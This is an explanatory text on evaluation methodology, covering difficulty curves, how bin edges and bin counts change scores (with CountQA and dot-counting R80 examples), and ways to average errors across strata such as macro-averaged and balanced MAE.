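Anyone who reports the effect of a change by difficulty level should also give the scores for each level from before the change. Chen and colleagues conclude that skill carries over from hard problems to easy ones but not the other way, citing the level 5 specialist's 94.5% on level 1 and the level 1 specialist's 52.0% on level 5. But in the table, the model already scored 95.5% on level 1 and 52.0% on level 5 before this training, so the two figures mostly show that level 5 is harder. The smaller model's results support their conclusion better. On new level 5 questions, it scored 22.5% without extra training, 32.5% after training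 on level 1 and 47.5% after training on level 5.

### The shape of a difficulty curve

Scores plotted in order of difficulty level form a difficulty curve, which gives information that an average leaves out. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that the model DeepSeek-R1 averages 79.8% on AIME problems, but that this figure doesn't indicate its chances on a particular problem, even one that is clearly very easy or very hard. They had a language model rate 16,108 items on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, from 0 to 5 or more. For each kind, they plotted a system's success rate against the level of demand and fitted a logistic curve. They define the system's ability as the level of demand at which the curve crosses 50%.

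The crossing point is a useful summary, but it leaves out most of the shape. These three invented models all average 60% and all fall below 50% between levels 3 and 4:

| Shape | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 90% | 75% | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Cliff | 98% | 97% | 95% | 8% | 2% |
| Errors at the easy end | 74% | 70% | 62% | 48% | 46% |

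A user who can recognize level 4 problems could rely on the second model for easier problems. The other two models' answers need checking at every level.

Accuracy can fall steadily as a task gets longer, even if no single step gets harder. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it will complete 10 steps without error 90% of the time, 50 steps 61% of the time and 200 steps only 13% of the time. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) suggests this as one explanation for failures on tasks that are tedious but not hard. One task was to count how often certain words occur in a paragraph. GPT-4o always succeeded with one word and a short paragraph, but only 30% of the time with six words and a longer paragraph, even with five tries at each problem. The reasoning model o1 succeeded 95% of the time in the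 six-word case, but less than 40% of the time on much longer texts.

Evaluators can check this explanation by plotting the logarithm of accuracy against the number of steps. Independent errors at a constant rate give a straight line. If the line bends downwards, either the steps are getting harder or the length of the text is causing additional errors.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested language models on puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Ordinary models did better than reasoning models on the simplest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on moderately complex ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model suddenly failed completely.

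Malek and colleagues relay two objections, that some of the puzzles had no solution and that some answers may have been too long for the models' output limits. Either problem would produce a score of zero whatever the model's ability. Before reporting that accuracy drops sharply beyond some difficulty level, evaluators should check that the items beyond it have solutions and that the answers fit within the system's output limit.

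The choice of horizontal axis can also create a cliff. A Tower of Hanoi with N discs takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. Suppose a system makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A system that is equally good at every move can still seem to collapse after eight discs when its success is plotted against the number of discs. But *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that models sometimes made their first error earlier on larger puzzles, for example after about 50 moves with 12 discs but after more than 100 with 10. If the error rate were constant, the first error would come at about the same move in both puzzles, on average. If the difference holds over many attempts, the larger puzzles must be harder in some way besides needing more moves.

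A curve of accuracy against difficulty can't fall below what guessing would achieve. In *RELIC* (2025), models decide whether a string of symbols follows a given set of grammar rules. As the rules multiply and the strings get longer, accuracy falls to nearly the guessing rate for all models. The guessing rate belongs on the plot because a reader who expects a failing system to score zero could mistake such a result for partial success.

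A floor effect can also hide a drop in accuracy, because a model that already fails a problem can't do worse on it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tests the effect of adding a misleading detail to problems from a graduate economics exam. The detail lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, and by 21.4 points on problems that a model had solved at least half the time without it. The drop was largest on problems that the models had rated as easy, but those ratings are a poor measure of difficulty. Apart from the very hardest problems, they had little to do with whether a model succeeded.

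### Errors on easy items

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested the common assumption that a system which solves hard problems will also solve easy ones. They gave five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions, to 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from the LLaMA and BLOOM families. They scored each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on people's expectations of how many others would fail it, and plotted the results in 30 intervals.

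Accuracy fell as expected difficulty rose, so people's expectations were somewhat useful for predicting errors. But the models made errors in almost every difficulty range. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% even on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on items of medium and high difficulty.

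The plots also separated wrong answers from refusals and other non-answers. Earlier models often gave no usable answer, while later models usually gave a plausible but wrong answer. The later models also did not refuse more often as the questions got harder. A curve that shows only accuracy would hide the difference between these failures.

These models are now several generations old, and the researchers excluded systems that use tools or advanced reasoning techniques. In later work, the problem is smaller but still present. Malek and colleagues took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words in each to make the answer obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both take on the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, but showing this takes a proof. In the easy version, there are 15 purple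 and 15 yellow chameleons, which can pair off and all turn maroon.

Models from early 2025, including reasoning models, did well on the originals and poorly on the easy versions, often repeating the reasoning that fits the original. When the researchers changed an easy version's setting but kept its logic, for instance by replacing chameleons with football fans, every model did better, so the errors came at least partly from memory of the famous puzzle. Labeling puzzles by the number of steps needed would correctly place the easy versions in the easiest level, but accuracy at that level would look oddly low.

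*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on word puzzles with spelling rules. The models missed familiar words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people find them easily. The rate at which performance fell as puzzles got harder for people varied about tenfold between models, so one model's curve is a poor guide to another's.

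In the newest study, Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models got about 97% of easy questions right on a single try. The researchers also grouped each question with three close variants and counted a group as passed only if the model got all four questions right on four tries each, or 16 tries in all. The five models passed 85.8% of the groups on average. If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, only 61% of the groups would pass. The errors must therefore be concentrated in a limited number of questions that a model gets wrong repeatedly.

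Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the 18 models' wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. The share is high partly because 58% of the questions include an image. Because of how Kelly and colleagues selected the questions, their results don't show how common such errors are among easy questions in general. An evaluator could find such errors by giving models several tries at each item in the easiest stratum and then splitting that stratum by type of task.

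## Dividing a numerical range into bins

Evaluators can sort items by a measurable quantity, such as the distance to an object, the temperature or the number of objects in a picture, without difficulty labels. They have to choose the quantity and the edges, which are the values where one bin ends and the next begins. Moving an edge can change a bin's score even if the system's answers stay the same.

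### Choosing the variable

The binning variable can be a property of the input, which users can often measure beforehand, or the true value that the system has to predict. Binning by the true value shows, for example, how well a sensor works when a patient's true heart rate is above 150. But a nurse who sees only the sensor's reading can't tell which bin the patient belongs in. For forecasts, binning by the observed outcome can also give better scores to forecasters who exaggerate.

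In object counting, the number of objects is both a property of the picture and the correct answer. Tamarapalli, Grover and colleagues (2025), in *CountQA*, took 1,001 photographs of everyday scenes that they chose for crowding, clutter and partly hidden objects. They counted the objects on the spot, where they could look from several angles. They then put 1,528 questions, such as how many eggs are visible, to 15 vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and reply in text. The best model in August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave exactly the right number 42.9% of the time:

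| Objects to count | Questions | Exact answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 287 | 173 | 60.3% |
| 6 to 10 | 568 | 250 | 44.0% |
| 11 to 20 | 445 | 175 | 39.3% |
| 21 to 50 | 192 | 53 | 27.6% |
| Over 50 | 36 | 5 | 13.9% |
| All | 1,528 | 656 | 42.9% |

(The paper prints only the percentages for each bin. The numbers of questions follow from them and add up to the full 1,528.)

The number of objects can't be the only source of errors, since the model failed on four in ten questions with five objects or fewer. Some objects were partly hidden, and some questions were about only part of what was visible, such as the white hexagons on a tiled surface.

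An apparent effect of one variable can also come from another. Tamarapalli and colleagues labelled each photograph as focused or cluttered, and OpenAI's o4-mini did slightly better on the cluttered ones (35.7% against 32.8%). They think this is because the cluttered scenes contained fewer objects, an average of 11.5 against 15.7. Comparing cluttered and focused photographs whose object counts fall in the same bin would test this explanation.

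The way of scoring matters too. An exact answer is a much stricter requirement for 100 objects than for five. With a tolerance of 10%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.0% on 11 to 20 objects and 66.7% above 50, so the decline at high counts disappears. But this tolerance accepts 21 different answers for a picture of 100 objects and only one for a picture of five. It makes sense to report both scores. (The tolerant scores may contain a few marking errors. For 1 to 5 objects they are almost 3 points above the exact score, although no wrong whole number is within 10% of such a small count.)

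### Placing the edges

**Equal-width bins** are easy to read and to reuse on another dataset. They work well when items are spread fairly evenly over the range, but often they aren't. The counts in CountQA go up to 400. If eight bins each covered 50 objects, the first would hold 1,492 of the 1,528 questions, leaving 36 for the other seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 43.6% in the first bin, and that single score would hide its decline from 60.3% to 27.6% within the bin.

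**Equal-count bins**, such as quarters or fifths of the items, give every score about the same precision, but they merge sparse parts of the range with their neighbours. Fifths of CountQA would contain about 306 questions each. Only 228 questions involve more than 20 objects, so the top bin would need another 78 from the 11-to-20 range. If the model did as well on those 78 as on that range overall, it would score about 29% in the top bin, which would hide its 13.9% score above 50 objects. The edges also depend on the dataset, since the top fifth may start at 18 objects in one and at 60 in another. Researchers have to use the same numerical edges to compare results across datasets.

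Bins that widen as the numbers grow are a compromise. If each upper edge is a fixed multiple of the one before, the bins have equal width on a logarithmic scale. Five such bins from 1 to 400 would end at about 3, 11, 36, 121 and 400. Bins like these suit variables for which ratios matter more than differences. For example, going from 5 objects to 10 probably changes the task more than going from 205 to 210. The CountQA bins roughly follow this pattern.

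Researchers who generate their own test items can make bins equal in both width and number of items. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, drew 50 basic images of simple shapes, ten in each of five bins from 0–9 to 40–50 objects. They then varied the colours, shapes and textures while keeping every object in place. For coloured objects, the average error of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 8% of the true count in the lowest bin to 40% in the highest.

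Sengupta and colleagues say the error rises steadily with the number of objects for all models. But on images with varied shapes, the error of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model peaked at 18.5% for 20 to 29 objects and was 13.2% for 40 to 50. This may be chance, because all the variants in a bin come from the same ten layouts, so one unusually hard layout can count many times in the bin's score.

**Edges with a meaning in the field** often tell the reader more than either kind of automatic edge. Take a system that looks for pedestrians from a moving car. If the car travels at speed v, the brakes come on after a delay t and the car then slows at a rate a, it stops after

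d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a delay of one second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance d is about 28 metres. If the system first detects a pedestrian closer than that, the car cannot stop in time. A bin edge at 28 metres separates these cases from those in which the car can stop, whereas a bin from 20 to 40 metres would mix the two. Similarly, a bin for a pollution sensor should not extend across the legal limit.

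Wibbeke, Rohjans and Rauh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression*, note that researchers commonly set bins by how often values occur. They suggest that bin edges based on the field may be more appropriate when the important values are uncommon. Such edges may leave a bin with few items. If so, evaluators should collect more items for it or report how uncertain its score is.

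### How many bins

A widely used guide to bin width is the Freedman–Diaconis rule:

width = 2 × IQR × N^(−1/3)

N is the number of items, and IQR is the interquartile range, the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles. For 1,000 items with an IQR of 40, N^(−1/3) is 0.1, so the bin width is 2 × 40 × 0.1 = 8. A range of 200 then needs 25 bins.

With 8,000 items the width would be 4, giving 50 bins. The average number of items per bin would rise from 40 to 160, so extra data makes the bins both narrower and fuller.

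Statisticians designed the rule to show the shape of a distribution in a histogram, not to score accuracy. Forty items give an imprecise accuracy score. The standard error is 8 percentage points if the true accuracy is 50%, and bins at the ends of the range usually have even fewer items. The rule is therefore more useful for seeing how the items are spread before merging bins into fewer strata.

The rule also works poorly when a few values are very large. In CountQA, the lower quartile is between 6 and 10 objects and the upper quartile is between 11 and 20, so the interquartile range is at most 14. The rule gives bins at most 2.4 objects wide, so there would be at least 165 of them. More than 140 of these would lie above 50 objects, where there are only 36 questions, so most would be empty.

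No formula removes the trade-off between narrow and wide bins. Wibbeke and colleagues say bins should be narrow enough to show local differences in performance but wide enough to hold a meaningful number of items.

### What happens when an edge moves

Wibbeke and colleagues also warn that a small shift in an edge can greatly change the score of a sparse bin. The size of the change is easy to calculate. If a bin has n items and an average score of s, and m more items with an average score of t join it, its score changes by

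m / (n + m) × (t − s)

The top bin of CountQA has 36 questions, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro answered five correctly. Suppose that six questions have between 46 and 50 objects, that another six have between 51 and 55, and that the model got three of each six right. The middle row of this table is real, and the other two follow from these assumptions:

| Top bin starts at | Score in the top bin | Score in the bin below |
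|---|---|---|
| 46 objects | 8 of 42 = 19.0% | 50 of 186 = 26.9% |
| 51 objects | 5 of 36 = 13.9% | 53 of 192 = 27.6% |
| 56 objects | 2 of 30 = 6.7% | 56 of 198 = 28.3% |

Shifting the edge by five objects either way takes the top score from 6.7% to 19.0%, while the fuller bin below hardly changes.

Bin edges can affect rankings too. OpenAI's o3 also got five of the 36 questions right, so it tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top bin, although it trailed by almost 9 points overall. Moving the edge past a single question that only one of the models answered correctly would break the tie.

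This is why evaluators should fix the bin edges before they see any scores. Someone who chooses afterwards can pick the edge that gives 6.7% and report a collapse, or the one that gives 19.0% and report a gradual decline. They may do this without intending to mislead, because an edge next to a run of errors looks like a natural place to divide the data. Evaluators can still look at how the inputs are distributed, since this reveals nothing about the system's performance. If the results suggest a better edge, evaluators can test it on new items.

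The report should state the edges and the number of items in each bin. Recalculating the scores with slightly shifted edges is also worthwhile. In CountQA, the score falls from 60.3% for 1 to 5 objects to 27.6% for 21 to 50. This decline is large and involves hundreds of questions, so modest shifts in the edges would not remove it. The further drop above 50 objects is much less certain. Five of 36 answers were correct in that bin, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 29%.

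The margins of error that Tamarapalli and colleagues report for each bin are not useful here. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 44.9% on the 287 questions with the fewest objects, and they give a margin of 0.00 points when it should be about 6.

### Separate and cumulative ranges

The bins so far have been separate ranges, so each item counts in only one of them. Some reports instead use cumulative ranges, such as "up to 10 objects", "up to 20" and "up to 50", each of which contains all the smaller ones. The two kinds of score look alike in a table, but they can differ greatly. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's results again:

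| Upper limit | Score in the separate range | Score on everything up to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 objects | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| 10 objects | 44.0% | 49.5% |
| 20 objects | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| 50 objects | 27.6% | 43.6% |
| No limit | 13.9% | 42.9% |

When the range grows to include pictures with more than 50 objects, the cumulative score falls by less than a point, even though the model fails on most of those pictures, because easy items stay in every later average and outweigh the hard ones. Cumulative ranges also overlap, so they are not strata, and the overall score is not a weighted sum of the scores for those ranges.

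Cumulative scores are useful when only values on one side of a limit matter. A shop that never has more than 50 objects on a shelf may want one score for all counts up to 50, provided its pictures have a mix of counts similar to the benchmark's. A score can also cover all counts above a limit. For example, the model scored 25.4% on pictures with more than 20 objects.

A reader who knows the number of items can recover the separate scores. If N₁ items up to the lower limit have an average score of C₁, and N₂ items up to the higher limit have an average of C₂, the score between the limits is

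(N₂ × C₂ − N₁ × C₁) / (N₂ − N₁)

For the pictures with more than 50 objects, this is (1,528 × 0.429 − 1,492 × 0.436) / 36, or about 14%. Because this bin has only 36 pictures, rounding both cumulative scores to a tenth of a percentage point can shift the result by up to 4 points.

### Measuring how far a model can count

Another approach is to measure how far along the range a system remains reliable. In October 2026, Jia, Geng and colleagues did this with nine newer vision-language models in *Give the Model a Finger*. Their main test uses black dots on a white background, so nothing is hidden and it is clear what to count. The images contain every number of dots from 1 to 10, then 12, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Each number has 12 images: four with the dots in a near-regular grid, four with random positions and four with clusters. The researchers tested five of the models on all the images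 and the other four on only some of the numbers, with four images for each.

The researchers asked for a single number as the answer, though most of the models could reason privately first. They summarize each model's results with a measure called R80, the largest number of dots up to which the model stays at 80% accuracy or better. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the share of exact answers for each number of dots.
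2. Fit a curve that never rises as the number of dots grows. Wherever accuracy goes up from one number to the next, replace both values with their average, weighted by the number of images. Repeat this until no rises are left.
3. Take the largest tested number at which the fitted curve is still at 80% or above.

Here is an invented model with 12 images per number:

| Dots | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
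|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 75% | 92% | 83% | 58% | 83% | 25% |
| Fitted curve | 100% | 100% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 71% | 71% | 25% |

Accuracy rises between 6 and 7 dots, so the fit gives both their average, 20 correct answers out of 24, or 83%. The same happens at 9 and 10, which get 71%. R80 is therefore 8. The fit makes R80 less sensitive to individual weak or lucky results. Stopping at the first result below 80% would have given 5 because of one weak result at 6 dots, and taking the last result above 80% would have given 10 because of one lucky result.

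If the fitted curve is still at 80% or above at the largest number tested, R80 is known only to be at least that number. Statisticians call such a value right-censored. If the largest number tested is 60, evaluators should report R80 as "at least 60" and should not average it with other models' results as if it were exactly 60. Testing larger numbers can then locate R80.

Jia and colleagues had this problem with the two strongest models, which were still at or near 80% with 60 dots. They added 30 images with 80, 100, 120, 150 or 200 dots. The table shows the final R80 values, along with the share of exact answers on two sets of photographs:

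| Model | R80 (dots) | 95% interval for R80 | Photographs of 2–10 objects | Photographs of 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 3–20 | 74.4% | 22% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 6–15 | 58.9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 6–7 | 62.2% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 6–9 | 65.6% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 4–9 | 71.1% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 3–12 | 66.7% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 6–50 | 74.4% | 24% |
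| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100–200 | 88.9% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 50–200 | 92.2% | 51% |

According to Jia and colleagues, all nine models were at ceiling with up to four dots, yet R80 ranges from 3 to 150. The value of 3, for Grok 4.20, is very uncertain, as its interval shows. Grok 4.20 was one of four models that saw fewer images, and with four images per number, a single error lowers accuracy to 75%. R80 also has to be one of the numbers tested, so a model's true limit may lie between its R80 and the next number tested. For the two strongest models, that range is 150 to 200. Their intervals end at 200 only because it was the largest number tested.

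The intervals come from bootstrapping. The researchers drew 1,000 new sets of images at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculated R80 for each set.

### R80 compared with bins

R80 needs no bin edges, and it's in a unit that users understand. Someone who has to count about 15 dots can see that a model with an R80 of 7 is unsuitable. But the 80% threshold is a choice that evaluators should make in advance, and R80 doesn't show how badly a model does beyond its limit.

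R80 can move in the opposite direction from average accuracy. When Jia and colleagues turned off the private reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, its accuracy on all dot images up to 60 rose from 53% to 60%, but its R80 fell from 7 to 4. The fall may be due to chance, since the interval for the original R80 extends down to 4.

Bins still give information when no model reaches the threshold. For the photographs of 8 to 80 objects, Jia and colleagues chose bins that widen with the count and sampled 40 photographs for each. No model reached 80% in any bin, so R80 would not have separated the models at all. The bins do separate them:

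| Objects | 8–15 | 16–25 | 26–40 | 41–60 | 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70.0% | 70.0% | 47.5% | 32.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.5% | 22.5% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

R80 also depends on the assumption that more objects are never easier to count. This is reasonable for dots, but photographs differ in more than the number of objects. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, with ten photographs for each number, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60% with seven objects and 100% with eight, nine and ten. A non-increasing fit to its results would be flat at 90% from four objects to ten and would hide the weak result at seven. That result may come from a few awkward photographs, but an evaluator would want to look at them.

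### What a short range hides

Many of the differences between these models appear only at high counts. If the dot test had stopped at 10, Claude Sonnet 5 and the two strongest Gemini models would probably all have scored an R80 of "at least 10". The R80 values range from 3 to 150, and about 95% of that range lies above 10, or 69% on a logarithmic scale.

The photographs show a similar pattern. Gemini 3.7 Flash is right 1.25 times as often as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 2 to 10 objects, and 2.3 times as often with 8 to 80. Its R80 for dots is about 21 times as high. Photographs and dots are different tasks, so these ratios don't measure the same thing. But someone who saw only the scores for 2 to 10 objects would have little reason to expect such a large gap elsewhere.

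Even a range that extends to 60 can be too short to show how a change in prompting may affect a model. Jia and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step in their visible answers. On a sample of 50 images with up to 60 dots, Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy only fell from 100% to 98%. On the longer test, its R80 fell from 150 to 80, although the two intervals overlap.

The written answers suggest a reason. The model counted row by row in six of its 30 replies about images with 80 or more dots, and all six totals were right. In the other 24, it estimated the number of dots in each region and added the estimates, which gave the right total only eight times.

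## Choosing how to average across strata

When two systems each lead in some strata, evaluators have to combine the stratum scores into one number to rank them, and the ranking can depend on the formula.

### Five ways to combine the scores

As before, s_k is the score on stratum k, w_k is the stratum's share of the benchmark's items, u_k is its share in actual use, and K is the number of strata. On easy, medium and hard questions, the invented model A scores 96%, 70% and 10%, and model B scores 90%, 72% and 48%.

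| Combined score | Formula | Question it answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-average | Σ w_k s_k | How often is the system right on this benchmark? | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Macro-average | (1/K) Σ s_k | How well does it do if every stratum matters equally? | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Re-weighted average, 90/8/2% use | Σ u_k s_k | How often will it be right in this use? | 92.2% | 87.7% |
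| Re-weighted average, 20/30/50% use | Σ u_k s_k | How often will it be right in this use? | 45.2% | 63.6% |
| Worst-stratum score | min s_k | How badly does it do where it is weakest? | 10.0% | 48.0% |
| Geometric mean | (s_1 × … × s_K)^(1/K) | How do systems compare in proportional terms? | 40.7% | 67.8% |

The re-weighted average is the most useful of these when evaluators know the mix of questions and all errors cost about the same. When they don't know the mix, they can still work out where the ranking changes. A leads by 6 points on easy questions and trails by 2 on medium and 38 on hard ones. If a share m of the user's questions is medium and a share h is hard, A's overall lead in points is

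6 − 8m − 44h

A user with no medium questions should therefore choose A if fewer than 13.6% of the questions are hard, and B otherwise.

A re-weighted average can also be computed directly from the individual items by giving each item in stratum k a weight of u_k / w_k. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Imbalanced Regression*, use this weighting to train models as if all values were equally common. For the macro-average of the invented benchmark, the weights are 0.48 for an easy question, 1.67 for a medium one and 3.33 for a hard one. A few lucky or unlucky answers to heavily weighted questions can move the result noticeably, so macro-averages are usually noisier than micro-averages.

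The worst-stratum score suits uses where a serious weakness in any stratum rules a system out, but it ignores all the other strata. Model A would still get 10% if its score on easy questions fell from 96% to 50%. With many small strata, the lowest score may be low partly by chance.

In a geometric mean, doubling the score on any stratum has the same effect, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts as much as one from 48% to 96%. A score of zero on one stratum makes the mean zero. The ranking can also depend on whether evaluators average accuracies or error rates. A's error rates of 4%, 30% and 90% have a geometric mean of 22.1%, while B's error rates of 10%, 28% and 52% have a geometric mean of 24.4%. A now looks better because B makes 2.5 times as many errors on easy questions. Arithmetic averages don't have this problem, since average accuracy and average error always add up to 100%.

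### Averaging errors over an outcome range

*Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Regression* (Baccianella, Esuli and Sebastiani, 2009) applied macro-averages, already common in classification, to errors on an ordered scale. Its example is a system that predicts a hotel reviewer's star rating from the text of the review. In its collection of TripAdvisor reviews, 45% have five stars, 34.5% have four and only 3.9% have one. A program that always answers "four stars" is at most one star off for 89% of the reviews.

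The usual score for this task is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the predicted and the true value. Baccianella and colleagues' version first computes the MAE for each true star rating and then averages the five results. Under this score the best constant answer is three stars, with an error of (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2. The table compares the best constant answer with a trained system, for the overall rating and for three aspects that reviewers rated separately:

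| Rating | Ordinary MAE, constant | Ordinary MAE, trained system | Macro-averaged MAE, constant | Macro-averaged MAE, trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.631 | 0.621 | 1.200 | 0.788 |
| Value | 0.756 | 0.847 | 1.200 | 1.085 |
| Rooms | 0.710 | 0.822 | 1.200 | 1.132 |
| Service | 0.796 | 0.818 | 1.200 | 1.111 |

The trained system barely beats the constant on the overall rating by ordinary MAE and loses to it on the other three, but it wins on all four by macro-averaged MAE. The best constant sometimes differs between the two scores, but this doesn't explain the reversal, because no constant can have a macro-averaged MAE below 1.2 and the trained system therefore beats them all. The two scores would be identical if every rating value were equally common in the test set.

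Kowatsch, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Imbalance in Regression Datasets*, show how far ordinary MAE can mislead. They generated data in which the true values cluster around 0 and 1, and trained a small neural network on increasingly uneven mixes. The test data had the same mix as the training data. The last row below is the macro-average of the two errors above it:

| Values near 0 for every value near 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
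|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAE | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| MAE for values near 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MAE for values near 1 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Macro-averaged MAE | 0.105 | 0.135 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

As the mix of values becomes more uneven, the network ends up predicting about 0 nearly every time. Ordinary MAE falls by half, while the error on the rarer values rises tenfold.

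For a continuous outcome, such as a temperature, balanced MAE, or bMAE, is the macro-average over K bins of equal width:

bMAE = (1/K) Σ_k (average absolute error of the items in bin k)

The result is in the same unit as the outcome and approximates a system's average error if every value in the range were equally likely.

### Ordinary and balanced error on nine sensor tasks

In *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026) compared the two errors on nine tasks in which a model estimates a quantity from the readings of other sensors. They trained the same type of neural network ten times for each task, with a different random seed each time, and averaged the results. PM10 and PM2.5 are concentrations of airborne particles in Beijing. In the three speed tasks, the model estimates how fast a racing car slides sideways.

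| Task | Ordinary MAE | Balanced MAE | Balanced / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM2.5 | 38.4 | 185.3 | 4.83 |
| PM10 | 54.7 | 242.1 | 4.43 |
| Sideways speed, Monterey | 0.129 | 0.438 | 3.40 |
| Sideways speed, Targa '13 | 0.051 | 0.095 | 1.88 |
| Chemical concentration | 0.056 | 0.093 | 1.67 |
| Heart rate | 4.13 | 5.16 | 1.25 |
| Tyre temperature | 3.11 | 3.43 | 1.10 |
| Sideways speed, Targa '14 | 0.073 | 0.078 | 1.07 |
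| Battery charge | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 1.06 |

The PM10 result comes mostly from rare, heavily polluted hours, which are also when a city would issue health warnings. Above a concentration of 600, the network did about as badly as a baseline that always predicts the median of the training data. Over the whole range, that baseline has a balanced MAE of about 352, so the network's 242 is only 31% lower.

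An uneven dataset doesn't always produce a large gap between the two errors. The gap is

bMAE − MAE = Σ (1/K − w_k) e_k

where e_k is the MAE in bin k. It is zero if the error is the same in every bin, however unevenly the items are spread. Puetz and colleagues measure unevenness by comparing how densely the training values lie in the middle of the range and in the tails. By this measure the Targa '14 data are more uneven than the PM10 data (16.8 against 12.9), but the network's two errors on Targa '14 are almost equal.

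A balanced MAE can be large even when a better model couldn't reduce it much. The researchers also found that, at the top of the PM10 range, the true values within groups of 20 training examples with similar sensor readings had more than 3.5 times the variance of the whole dataset. If similar inputs lead to such different outcomes, part of the error probably comes from information missing from the inputs.

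### Many-, medium- and few-shot regions

Researchers working with uneven outcome data usually report a separate error for each of three regions instead of one balanced error. The regions group bins by their number of training examples. Bins with more than 100 are many-shot, those with fewer than 20 are few-shot, and the rest are medium-shot. The separate errors show whether a model does worse where it had few training examples.

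Puetz and colleagues object that the thresholds come from classification and are arbitrary for a continuous outcome, since the number of examples in a bin depends on the bin's width. Some regions may also be empty. The battery task has only a many-shot region, and the tyre task has no many-shot region.

Test items can also be spread unevenly within a region. For PM2.5, the few-shot region runs from about 300 to 1,000, but most of its test items are near 300. The few-shot error averages over items, so the highest concentrations have little influence on it. It is 159.8, lower than the balanced MAE of 185.3 for the entire range, even though that range includes all the common, easy values.

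Three errors also don't give a single ranking. To show this, Puetz and colleagues invented four predictors whose error depends only on how far the true value is from the training mean:

| Predictor | Error at the mean | Error 40% of the range away |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in the tails | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Mediocre everywhere | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Good everywhere | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Good only in the tails | 10.5 | 1.0 |

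The last predictor, the tail specialist, is the best of the four in the medium- and few-shot regions and the worst in the many-shot region. Its plain average of the three errors is 2.13, lower than the mediocre predictor's 2.88. Balanced MAE can reverse this order. If the training mean is in the middle of the range, the averages over the full range are about 3.1 for the tail specialist and 2.7 for the mediocre predictor.

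The researchers then varied the test data from an even spread to one concentrated around common values. The four predictors ranked in three different orders by ordinary MAE but always in the same order by balanced MAE. This follows almost directly from the definition, because each predictor's error at a given true value is fixed. With a real model, a new test set may also contain easier or harder inputs within the same bin, which could change the model's error there.

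### Comparing methods across tasks

Balanced MAE can't be averaged over tasks with different units, such as heart rate and tyre temperature. Puetz and colleagues therefore divide it by the balanced MAE of the program that always answers with the training median:

bMASE = bMAE of the model / bMAE of the median program

A value of 1 means the model is no better than the median program, and 0 means it makes no errors. The researchers combine the nine values with a geometric mean, which avoids a problem with arithmetic means of ratios, where the system that looks better can depend on whose errors are the denominator. Suppose system X has errors of 1 and 4 on two tasks, and system Y has errors of 2 and 2. X's errors divided by Y's are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so X looks 25% worse than Y. Y's errors divided by X's are 2 and 0.5, which have the same arithmetic mean, so Y looks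 25% worse than X. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

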